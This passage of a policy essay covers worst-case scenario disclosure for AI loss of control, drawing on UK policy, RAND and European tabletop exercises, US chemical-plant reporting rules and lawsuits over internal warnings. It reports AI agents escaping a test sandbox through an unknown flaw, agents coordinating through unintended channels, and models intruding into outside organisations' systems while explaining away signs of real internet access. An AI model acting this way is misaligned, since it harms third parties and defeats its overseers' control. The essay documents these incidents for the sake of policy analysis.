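Officials may also worry about seeming sensational. When Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems evading human control in October 2025, he added that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". A published worst case about AI would probably attract the same kind of headline as Yellowhammer. Some of the science department's register may also be too sensitive to print, since it covers defence and national security. The government could treat those entries as it treats entries on infrastructure attacks, by publishing the consequences and withholding the details of targets.

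### Preparations after the incidents of summer 2026

It is also unclear how much the government has planned its response to the unpublished scenarios. Shortly after Jarvis's answer, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* to an MP's question about how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control. He described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, but named no coordinating body or procedure. One may have existed, but the question gave him an obvious opportunity to mention it.

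That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all reported that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, that one agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and that in another case hundreds of agents had coordinated through an unintended channel for several days. All the incidents arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and Narayan said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The AI Security Institute, a government body, stopped the relevant work, investigated its own incident and published the results, although the department had still not published its scenarios of imagined failures.

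Narayan also announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to help the government respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October the Cabinet Office said that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to such incidents. The Cabinet Office would also consider whether to address loss of control through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and how to have near misses reported. These steps suggest that the government was preparing seriously but that much of the work was only beginning.

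### RAND's AI crisis exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has published the kind of material that Britain withheld after Cygnus. The British government commissioned one of its studies, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The study recommended that developers agree in advance how to escalate a warning and that they hold regular exercises to test the procedure.

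Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential* a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times from the spring of 2025. Participants spent two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. In the first half, a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

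Participants could not settle on a response until they knew who had attacked. They wanted to deter further military action, perhaps around Taiwan, if it was China, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI system, and they did not think they could do both. They looked for steps useful in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. In every session they wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but they doubted that the government knew which those were or could reach the companies that ran them. They also wanted a response plan written before the crisis, and said the United States had not done the thinking to produce one.

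The exercises are better evidence of what informed people ask for under pressure than of how a government would behave. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and one session consisted mostly of junior analysts. RAND's researchers also wrote the scenario, adjusted it slightly between sessions and decided which parts of the discussion were most important. Because investigators in the scenario struggle to find the culprit, participants were always likely to call for better investigation.

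Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, tested a misuse scenario instead, with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, helped to develop the exercises. In each country, between 15 and 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model that the government had funded and promoted, to carry out large-scale cyber attacks. Then a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the government lost its influence over the first developer.

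The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed a threshold. They were also reluctant to act against FlowGPT's developer, since that meant admitting the government had backed the wrong company. Cameron's ministers had a similar difficulty with planning for a possible exit from the EU. The players could not independently judge the model, so they depended on whatever risk assessment the developer chose to give them. They wanted governments to use public funding and contracts to get more information from developers before a crisis.

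RAND could publish its reports more easily than the Department of Health could publish its report on Cygnus. In the Robot Insurgency report, Smith and colleagues describe the participants by agency and seniority without naming them, and they explain what the AI agents attacked but not how. More importantly, the participants played invented committees, so publication did not expose failures in any department's own plan. This also makes the reports less useful for finding out whether a particular government is ready. An official exercise on loss of control would have to test real plans, telephone numbers and legal powers, so its report would be more embarrassing to publish.

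The European officials also considered what to tell the public during a crisis, and found that specific, practical information for the people most exposed was more useful than silence or broad warnings. Britain's public statements on loss of control have so far been mostly broad. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control and called for an international agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A water company, for example, would still have no official British scenario of losing control of AI against which to test its plans.

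## Worst-case scenarios from American chemical plants

American law requires thousands of chemical plants to write worst-case scenarios. Each plant must work out how far a poisonous cloud or an explosion could reach and how many people live within that distance, and report both to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). This is the closest precedent for requiring AI developers to describe catastrophes their systems could cause. In the summer of 1999, as the first reports were arriving, Congress had to decide who else could read them.

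### The Risk Management Program

In 1984, a chemical release in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded with several laws, including section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, and EPA set up the Risk Management Program to carry it out. It applies to any site that has more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance in a process. The owner must assess the hazards, work to prevent accidents and file a risk management plan with EPA, which state and local emergency planners can obtain. About 15,000 sites had filed plans by April 2000, according to *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (EPA and Department of Justice, 2000). Refineries and chemical works have to file, as do many food factories, farm suppliers and utilities.

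A plan opens with a prose summary, and most of the rest is numbers and tick boxes. The scenarios are in the offsite consequence analysis. For the worst case, under EPA guidance, the plant assumes that a single vessel or pipe fails and releases the largest possible quantity, and picks the failure that would spread harm furthest. It normally has to assume a light wind and very stable air, which keep a cloud from dispersing. It can factor in passive protection, such as an earth bank around a tank, because that works without power or people, but not active protection, such as a shut-off valve that needs a signal.

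The plant must also describe an alternative release, a more likely accident such as a leaking transfer hose. The regulation, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2022), requires the plant to choose an accident that would still reach people or land outside the site, unless none exists. For this scenario, the plant can assume typical weather and take its active protection into account.

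For both scenarios, the plant reports the distance to the "endpoint", the place where the cloud, heat or blast is weak enough that a short exposure is unlikely to cause serious injury. It also estimates how many people live within that distance and notes any schools, hospitals or parks there, but the form has no field for how likely the scenario is.

### A ton of chlorine

A water-treatment plant might keep chlorine in one-ton cylinders. The worst case involves only one vessel, so the plant would count 2,000 pounds of chlorine even if ten cylinders stood side by side. Under EPA's rule, the plant would assume that the toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, at 200 pounds a minute. The endpoint for chlorine is 0.0087 milligrams per litre of air, according to slides from the California CUPA Training Conference (2020), an event for local inspectors. At that concentration, a ton of chlorine would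 fill a cube of air about 470 metres on each side.

A real cloud thins greatly as it drifts away from the cylinder, so the plant looks up the distance in a table or uses a model. EPA's *Minimum and Maximum Distance to Endpoint* explains that the agency's free calculator reports any distance over 25 miles as 25. If the distance is three miles, a circle with that radius covers about 28 square miles, and with 1,000 residents per square mile the plant would report about 28,000 people. No single release would reach them all, because the wind would carry the cloud in one direction.

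Suppose the alternative scenario is a hose leak that reaches a quarter of a mile, with about 200 people inside that circle. A fire chief might plan mainly around the hose leak, but a newspaper would almost certainly print the figure of 28,000. As with Yellowhammer, readers could easily mistake the worst case for a forecast, although here the plan also includes the milder scenario for comparison.

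### The plan to put the scenarios online

Under the Clean Air Act, the plans were to be available to the public. EPA designed an electronic form, and many members of its advisory committee recommended posting the completed plans on the internet. The FBI and other security agencies objected to posting the worst-case scenarios. They warned that anyone in the world could search thousands of plants for a target without leaving a record.

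EPA agreed to keep the scenarios off its website, but a member of the public might still have obtained the whole database in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it. Community and environmental groups, including the Working Group on Community Right-to-Know, argued that secrecy would not remove the chemicals. They thought the best protection against both accidents and attacks was for plants to store less of them, and that residents who knew the figures in the scenarios were most likely to demand this.

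The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which became law on 5 August 1999, exempted the scenarios from freedom of information requests and restricted public access to them for up to a year. During that time, the government had to assess how far posting them online would increase the risk of crime and how far publicity would encourage companies to prevent accidents, then write access rules that took account of both. The Act also removed propane and other flammable fuels from the programme where a site used them as fuel or sold them at retail, so some businesses no longer had to write scenarios.

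The Department of Justice assessed the risk of crime and concluded that posting the scenarios would give terrorists "one-stop shopping" for targets. It ranked the information by its value to them. The distance to the endpoint, the number of residents and the list of schools and hospitals ranked highest, because an attacker could use them to compare plants. Residents also had the most reason to want this information. The chemical, the quantity and how it escaped ranked second. Details of the plant's protective equipment ranked last, partly because much of that information was already public.

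The EPA, which assessed the benefits, concluded that disclosure would probably lead to fewer and less severe accidents. The two assessments could both be right, since publication could prevent accidents and also help attackers. But neither estimated the size of the effect it described, so officials couldn't calculate which was larger.

### Reading rooms and their limits

In August 2000 the two agencies settled on a middle course between secrecy and publication. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), the government must provide at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors can read the scenarios on paper and take notes, but they can't photocopy the pages or take them away. There are several other ways for a resident to learn something:

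| Where | What a resident can learn | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal reading room | Full scenarios for any ten plants a month | Photo identification and a signature |
| Federal reading room | Full scenarios for all plants that could affect the resident's area | Proof of living or working there, and a signature |
| Local emergency planning committee | Full scenarios for the same local plants | The committee must agree, but need not check identity |
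| EPA's address checker | Whether an address may lie within reach of a release | None |
| The plan's summary | A brief description of the possible consequences | None |

EPA may also post the less sensitive parts of a scenario online, such as the wind speed and the protective equipment. The distance, the population and the quantity of chemical are available only in the reading room.

These limits are aimed at someone who wants to compare thousands of plants. A visitor limited to ten plans a month would need 125 years to read all 15,000. The rules do much less to stop an attacker who has already chosen a plant, since they could show a driving licence and copy the figures into a notebook.

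The Act restricted officials more than companies. A plant could publish its own scenarios. In the first six months, most plants had to hold a public meeting about their plans, though small businesses could post a summary instead. Officials could tell the public what a scenario contained but could not hand over the pages or publish a national ranking. Anyone who wilfully broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million a year. EPA found that many state and local officials would not obtain or discuss the scenarios for fear of disclosing something by accident, even though the law did not punish accidental disclosure.

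This is a documented case of the "chilling effect" that Gove later warned Parliament about. Companies still wrote scenarios because they had no choice.

### Accidents, readers and attackers

Accidents were common when the government made these rules. From mid-1994 to mid-1999, plants in the programme had about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or shelter. According to the Department of Justice, nobody deliberately caused a release from an American industrial plant in those years. But in the previous two years the police had twice caught domestic groups planning one, and armies and terrorists abroad had used explosives to cause releases.

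EPA's best evidence that publicity improves safety came from a different programme, the Toxics Release Inventory, which publishes how much pollution each plant emits. Reported emissions fell by 43% after 1988 while industrial production rose by 28%, though EPA acknowledged that other factors contributed. A company can measure its routine emissions every year and show that it has cut them, but even a careless plant may go decades without a serious accident.

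The figures on public use are more convincing. The roughly 3,200 local planning committees received about 3,500 requests a year for data on hazardous chemicals, or around one each. Scorecard, a website that ranked polluters and explained the health effects, had more than half a million page views a month. Few people came to the public meetings on chemical plants, even when personally invited, but companies had more success when they took the information to places such as shopping malls. People seem to use information about local hazards when they come across it easily and somebody has explained it, and a reading room offers neither advantage.

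EPA's list, *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, shows that the rooms were still inconvenient to use in November 2025. Thirteen states, including Virginia and Minnesota, had none. Many EPA rooms required an appointment several days ahead so that staff could print the pages and have them delivered. The local committees could provide some of the missing access, but a 2023 survey found that about 1,240 of them, roughly a third, were inactive or of unknown status.

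There is little evidence to support the fear of attacks. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA cites a database of deliberate acts against chemical plants that Matteo Iaiani and colleagues compiled in 2021. It contains 84 incidents, but no terrorist attack on a North American plant since the 1970s. EPA also said that it knew of no new data linking the publication of sensitive plant information to crime. This is reassuring about the information that was already public, but much less so about the scenarios, because their most sensitive parts have been kept in reading rooms since 2000. We can't tell from the record whether the reading rooms prevented attacks or there were none to prevent.

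### Changes to public access up to 2026

Since 2017, EPA has repeatedly changed its mind about what else the public should know. That year it required plants to give basic information, such as the names of their chemicals, to anyone who asked. In 2019 it dropped the requirement, relying partly on the Department of Justice's assessment from 2000. EPA argued that even facts that were already public could help a criminal once gathered in one place.

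In 2024 EPA restored the duty toward people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, a distance that covers 90% of the worst-case scenarios for toxic releases. It also opened the Public Data Tool, a website with most of the plans' information except the scenarios. Until then EPA had restricted the whole database, although Congress had restricted only part of it. In 2000 the Department of Justice was somewhat reassured that turning scattered public records into a list of targets took technical skill. This is less reassuring now that AI agents can do much of the work.

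In February 2026 EPA proposed another change, under which plants would no longer have to answer requests from the public, who would use the website instead. EPA estimated that this would save plants $12.8 million a year. It would also remove the website's map and limit searches to a county or the name of a plant. EPA asked for views on taking the site offline permanently, but warned that this could deprive communities and emergency responders of critical information. EPA (2026) accepted comments until 11 May, and in August the law firm Spencer Fane still described the changes as a proposal. The full scenarios would stay in the reading rooms under every option.

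Under the 2024 rule, a plant must also record when it declines a safety recommendation to close a gap between the standards it was built to and current ones, and nearby residents can ask to see the reasons. EPA's proposal would abolish both the record and the residents' right to see it. Such a record is far more embarrassing to a company than a worst-case scenario. The figure of 28,000 people in the chlorine plant's circle comes from a formula that every competitor must use, but a declined recommendation shows that managers knew of a possible improvement and decided against it.

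Neither supporters nor opponents of the changes have good evidence about how disclosure affects accidents. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from an association of environmental journalists, reports that chemical releases causing injury or death had risen by nearly 50% in recent years. That is a good reason to worry about chemical safety, but it doesn't show whether more disclosure would have helped.

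### Applying the model to AI

The most useful feature of the chemical rules, as a model for AI, is that they make filing a worst-case scenario routine. Every comparable plant files one, so filing is not an admission of fault. An AI company that volunteers a frightening scenario lacks that protection. Europe and some American states have begun to require AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, but they give developers far more freedom over what to write than chemical plants have.

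Some of that freedom is unavoidable. Chemists have measured how chlorine spreads and how much of it injures people, so two engineers assessing the same cylinder should calculate similar distances. No such measurements exist for the attack on payment services described earlier. One expert might think that the AI agent saved the criminals a week, and another that they could never have succeeded without it. They could also disagree about how long the banks would cope. Loss of control is even harder to assess, because researchers don't agree on where it begins or what number to use as the endpoint. A developer that wanted its worst case to look mild could probably find a defensible assumption that made it so.

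The chemical scenarios are comparable partly because of physics, and partly because EPA chose the light wind, the ten-minute release and the single vessel that every company must assume. Assuming a single vessel may well understate the danger, since a fire could burst several cylinders, but it stops each company from choosing its own worst case. A regulator could set similar conventions for AI. It might, for example, tell developers to ignore any safeguard that depends on a person reading an alert, just as a chemical plant must ignore its active protection. That would have been the right assumption in the payments scenario, where nobody read the alert until Monday. Such conventions would not make the scenarios accurate, but they would make it harder to hide optimistic assumptions in them. Like the chemical rules, they could also spare developers from estimating a probability.

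The chemical rules on who may read a scenario are harder to copy for AI. EPA could draw a six-mile line around a plant's neighbours, but criminals can use an AI system from anywhere, so access to its scenarios would have to depend on what people are responsible for. A bank or a water company, for example, might have a claim to read about attacks on its own industry.

A reading room would also protect AI scenarios less well than chemical plant scenarios. It works for chemical plants because the main danger is that someone could compare thousands of them, and a monthly limit makes that slow. There are only a few leading AI developers, and the dangerous part of a scenario might be one paragraph on how to get past a safeguard, which a visitor could copy out in a minute. Congress provided a better model for such text when it told EPA to give the chemical plant scenarios to qualified researchers,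 including those from public interest groups, on condition that they did not pass them on. Researchers bound by the same condition could also check an AI company's redactions against the full text.

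## When a written warning becomes evidence: Ford, Google, Meta and Anthropic

Chemical plants have to write down their worst-case scenarios, but most warnings inside companies are voluntary. An engineer emails a manager about a weak part, or a researcher puts an awkward finding on a slide. If people are later harmed, they can use the email or slide as evidence that the company knew about the risk.

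### How a warning reaches a jury

In an American lawsuit, discovery covers emails, chat messages and drafts as well as formal reports. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must stop deleting material that may be relevant. Before then, it can usually delete old messages on a routine schedule. If it deliberately destroys evidence, the judge may tell jurors they can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the missing messages were unfavourable to the company.

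A victim who claims negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable company would have anticipated this kind of harm. An internal warning makes that easier to show but is rarely essential, because the test includes what the company should have known. Many states apply strict liability to defective products, so the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

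Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. California, where most of the leading American AI developers are based, allows them only on "clear and convincing evidence" of oppression, fraud or malice, as Advocate's *Punitive damages* explains. The California Supreme Court held in 1979 that drunk driving could count as malice if the driver consciously disregarded the probable danger. *Woolstrum v. Mailloux* quoted the rule that, in negligence and product cases, the defendant must have known that harm was probable and deliberately failed to avoid it. An old warning is most useful to a victim seeking punitive damages, because the dispute is about what the company actually knew.

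### Casper's argument and the replies

In *The 6D effect* (short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers"), AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that a single email can make managers more likely to deal with a danger. Once an employee has described the danger in writing, managers know that a future plaintiff may find the message through legal discovery, which makes ignoring the danger more expensive. Casper therefore advises employees of risky companies to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and wants AI developers to have explicit policies of documenting all such discussions.

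The threat works only if managers expect that somebody could sue and collect. A company has less to fear from one more damaging email if the disaster would cost more than the company is worth. Casper's mechanism should therefore be stronger for the attack on payment services described earlier than for the worst kinds of loss of control.

One of his three examples is also weak. He describes a ruling against the chemical company 3M, but in November 2023 a federal appeals court ordered that class action dismissed because the plaintiff could not trace the chemicals in his blood to particular companies. His best-known example is the Ford Pinto.

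Casper acknowledges the most obvious objection, that companies respond by steering talk off the record. He quotes business advice on how to avoid creating "bad documents". People who replied to him added that many of the messages lawyers worry about are harmless. Engineers speculate and exaggerate, and a company may pay to settle a weak claim because explaining an email to a jury would cost more. One railway engineer said that somebody had pointed out in an email that drivers could sound their horns more quietly than the rules allowed. According to him, manufacturers then made the horns on new trains louder, which annoyed everyone living near the line and saved nobody. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates a real weakness in the argument. A company that fears an email will deal with whatever danger somebody wrote down, which may not be its most serious one.

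Another critic doubted that the document adds much, since an engineer who warned the chief executive in person can tell the court about it. If the company replied that no record of the conversation existed, the victim's lawyer could show the jury the company's policy of not keeping records. But unlike a dated email, testimony depends on a witness who is willing to come forward, remembers the conversation years later and seems credible.

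### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns.

The California Court of Appeal wrote in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) that Ford knew from its own tests that the Pinto's fuel tank failed in rear impacts at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour in a collision with a car like the one that hit Gray. The test results had reached the executives who approved the Pinto for sale.

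The jury awarded about $3.1 million in compensation to Grimshaw and Gray's family, and $125 million in punitive damages to Grimshaw. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that amount. Even after the cut, the punitive damages, which rested on Ford's knowledge of the danger, more than doubled what it owed. The Gray family's claim went to the jury only on strict liability, so the family did not have to prove that anyone at Ford had known of the danger.

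The main witness on Ford's knowledge was Harley Copp, a former executive who had run its crash tests. He testified that top management had gone ahead to save money, knowing that the tank was vulnerable and that the fixes were cheap. His testimony supports the critic who thought a witness could take the place of a document. But Ford argued that the court should not have let Copp testify, and its lawyers had asked for the name of any "disgruntled" employee the other side planned to call. The appeal judges cited two reports by Ford engineers, from 1970 and 1971, that supported his account. In the 1971 report, the engineers had calculated how much Ford would save by delaying even minimal fixes.

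The famous Pinto memo is a different document. In the figures Mother Jones (1977) published from it, Ford valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each and added smaller sums for injuries and burned vehicles, for a total of $49.5 million. The safety improvement would have cost $11 per vehicle, or $137 million in total. Many readers concluded that Ford had calculated that letting Pinto drivers burn was cheaper than fixing the cars.

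*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz, showed that the memo had been largely misread. Ford wrote it in 1973 for the federal road safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule. The calculation covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks, far more than Ford's Pintos, and used the regulator's figure for the value of a life. The heading that Mother Jones printed refers to a rollover test, but the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end collisions. The memo can't have influenced the design of Gray's car, which had burned in 1972.

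Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous. According to his figures, which Danley reports in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), the car's overall death rate was 8.7% below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. But another comparison put its rate of fatal rear-end collisions with fire about a fifth above that of other small cars. Correcting the story of the memo doesn't clear Ford, because the crash tests and the 1971 report are still evidence against it.

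The misreading may still have taught other companies not to write such things. Shortly before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, California's highest court had encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Schwartz believed that many hesitated to do so because jurors found such calculations unconscionable. In an experiment that supports him, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave invented cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. He reported in 2000 that a company's careful risk analysis did not protect it from punitive damages, and that the mock jurors tended to award more when the company had put a higher value on a life. An AI developer that wrote down the probability of a catastrophe and the cost of preventing it would take the same risk.

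Judges can limit this by keeping documents from the jury. Epstein described a 1980 Indiana trial in which the judge excluded test results from before 1973 and the jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a later Pinto crash. But the exclusion may not explain the acquittal, because prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof than civil plaintiffs, and the charge mainly concerned Ford's failure to warn owners and repair the cars.

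### Google's disappearing chats

Google's employees learned to write less because of lawsuits, and the evidence for this is unusually good. In 2008, while the company faced antitrust scrutiny over an advertising deal with Yahoo, executives told staff to avoid speculation and sarcasm in writing and to think twice before discussing "hot topics". They also made "off the record" the default for internal chats. Later, Google ran training called "Communicate with Care". Employees could discuss sensitive topics with chat history off, and the system deleted those messages after 24 hours.

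Google largely left this choice to individual employees even after the US government and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued it in 2020. In Epic's case, Judge James Donato found that Google's efforts to preserve its chats "fell strikingly short". In December 2023 he told jurors they could infer that the deleted messages were unfavourable to Google, and they found for Epic.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. He was "taken aback" by how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail, and warned that a company that relies on employees to preserve evidence does so "at its own peril". But he imposed no sanction, because one would not have changed his decision. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over its advertising technology and said that its conduct "may well be sanctionable". She also found the other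 evidence sufficient.

Google lost despite deleting the chats, and in Epic's case the deletions gave the jury another reason to distrust the company. The deletions may still have helped Google. Mehta remarked that the search case lacked the blunt messages about crushing competitors that the government had found in earlier monopoly cases, and he connected this to how Google trained its employees. Google maintained that the government had received all the material information it needed, but nobody can check this without the deleted messages.

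These cases concerned competition, and an engineer who avoids the phrase "market share" may still report a safety fault. However, the settings applied to the whole chat system, and an engineer trained to be cautious about one subject may become cautious about others. The company also loses its record of why it made a decision. In the payments scenario, engineers investigating why nobody read the alert until Monday would depend partly on weekend messages that the system might already have deleted.

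### Meta's research on teenagers

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles about them that September. In one widely quoted slide, researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company, which soon renamed itself Meta, replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. As with Ford's memo, the slide reached the public without its context.

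Within weeks, Facebook restricted access to some internal discussions of safety. In September 2025, current and former employees made the more serious accusation that Meta had narrowed its later research. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that, after Haugen's leak, lawyers screened, edited and sometimes blocked studies of children's safety in virtual reality. According to the employees' disclosures, lawyers suggested involving counsel in sensitive research so that it would be legally privileged, and advised researchers not to collect evidence that children under 13 were using the products.

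Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples, and said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in that part of the company on social issues, including young people's safety. That number shows that research continued, but not whether lawyers had removed the most revealing questions from those studies.

Victims' lawyers have used both Meta's findings and its decisions to stop looking. In a filing unsealed in November 2025, they described a 2020 project in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta ended the project, which it says had a flawed method. One employee had warned that keeping the result quiet would look like what tobacco companies did. The filing also quoted a researcher who joked that Instagram was a drug and that "we're basically pushers". The remark may have been idle, but it would be hard to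 explain away to a jury.

The first big test came in Los Angeles, where a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child. In his opening statement, her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors internal emails and studies, including a survey from which, he said, Meta had learned that children who had been through trauma were especially vulnerable and that parental controls made little difference. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had set a $375 million penalty against Meta. Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal the New Mexico one.

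In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on its platforms to settle claims by 47 states, PBS News reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement ended a federal trial in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was expected to testify, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). That autumn, jury selection began in another case, CBS News reported in *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

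Jurors don't explain their verdicts, and Meta had many reasons to settle, so no one can say how much of this money Meta paid because of the internal documents. An executive at another company could still reasonably conclude that studying a product's harms is expensive. Stopping a study halfway is also risky, because lawyers can find records of the decision to stop. A company that cares only about lawsuits may be safest if it never starts the research and keeps no record of why.

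### How far legal privilege reaches

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a lawyer that a safeguard is broken, the company can keep the conversation private, but the other side in a lawsuit can still ask the engineer about the safeguard. Copying a lawyer into an email about engineering doesn't make it privileged, and Brinkema criticised Google for misusing privilege in this way.

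A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, a law firm had security consultants investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the consultants' report, because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. An AI developer that writes risk scenarios to make its systems safer would struggle to claim either protection for them.

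Some companies have asked for a third kind of privilege, for candid self-criticism. A federal court in Washington recognised one in 1970 for a hospital's reviews of patient care, but other courts have mostly been unwilling to extend it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused it for a shipping company's routine safety reviews. The judges said companies have many other reasons to carry out such reviews and would seldom stop because a plaintiff might read them. But Google's training suggests that fear that a plaintiff will read a document can change what employees write, even if the reviews continue. California's state courts can't create the privilege, because only the legislature may add new ones.

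Privilege also has an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. In October 2025 Yvonne Williams, a judge in the District of Columbia, applied it to communications between Meta's lawyers and researchers. She found that the lawyers had advised the researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce Meta's liability. Meta said the discussions were routine and that it had deleted no findings. A company that uses lawyers to weaken its research could therefore lose the privilege it hoped to gain by involving them.

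Legislators can offer more reliable protection. Congress wanted American states to list their most dangerous roads and railway crossings, but the states feared that crash victims would use the lists against them. In 1987 Congress barred the use of such lists as evidence in damages claims, and it later exempted them from discovery. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003, but ruled that it did not cover accident reports that the police had collected for their own purposes. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's scenarios while leaving its test results and monitoring records available to victims. Developers would probably write more candid scenarios, but victims would lose evidence that the developer had foreseen the harm. Casper relies on that evidence to make companies careful.

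### The intrusions of 2026 and the question from Congress

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a partner company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest of the three intrusions dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had reported a similar failure. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later found a fourth intrusion, from January.

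Eleven days after the disclosure, 22 members of Congress wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), they asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk of such an incident and, if so, what it had done and why that had not been enough. They also raised "potential negligence". A lawyer for one of the organisations would want the same answers to prove foreseeability. A larger group wrote to OpenAI, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

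Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) listed the question about warnings among those Anthropic had failed to answer fully. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and described this as a repeat of the earlier question. But this question is about how well Anthropic was watching the environments, and an employee might have warned in March that one could be open to the internet even if nobody saw anything odd in April. Such a warning would be evidence that Anthropic had foreseen the danger. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September in this letter and one to OpenAI, as his office announced in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

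The public record doesn't show why Anthropic left the question partly unanswered, but its lawyers would have had good reason to be careful. Any of the organisations could quote a yes in a lawsuit, and a no would let critics ask why a company that specialises in AI safety had failed to think of the risk. The lawmakers had sent a request, not a subpoena, so leaving the question open would have only political consequences.

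Anthropic had already published some relevant warnings itself. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it identified two failures in the models' behaviour: they had explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. In its later assessment of the intrusions, it said that the earlier examples had been milder and that its testing before release had given no warning of anything this severe.

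A plaintiff could use the system cards to show that Anthropic knew its models sometimes behaved recklessly. The cards would be weaker evidence that it knew a test environment might be open to the internet. To win punitive damages in California, the plaintiff would have to prove that Anthropic knew harm was probable and deliberately let it happen. Nothing published so far comes close to proving that.

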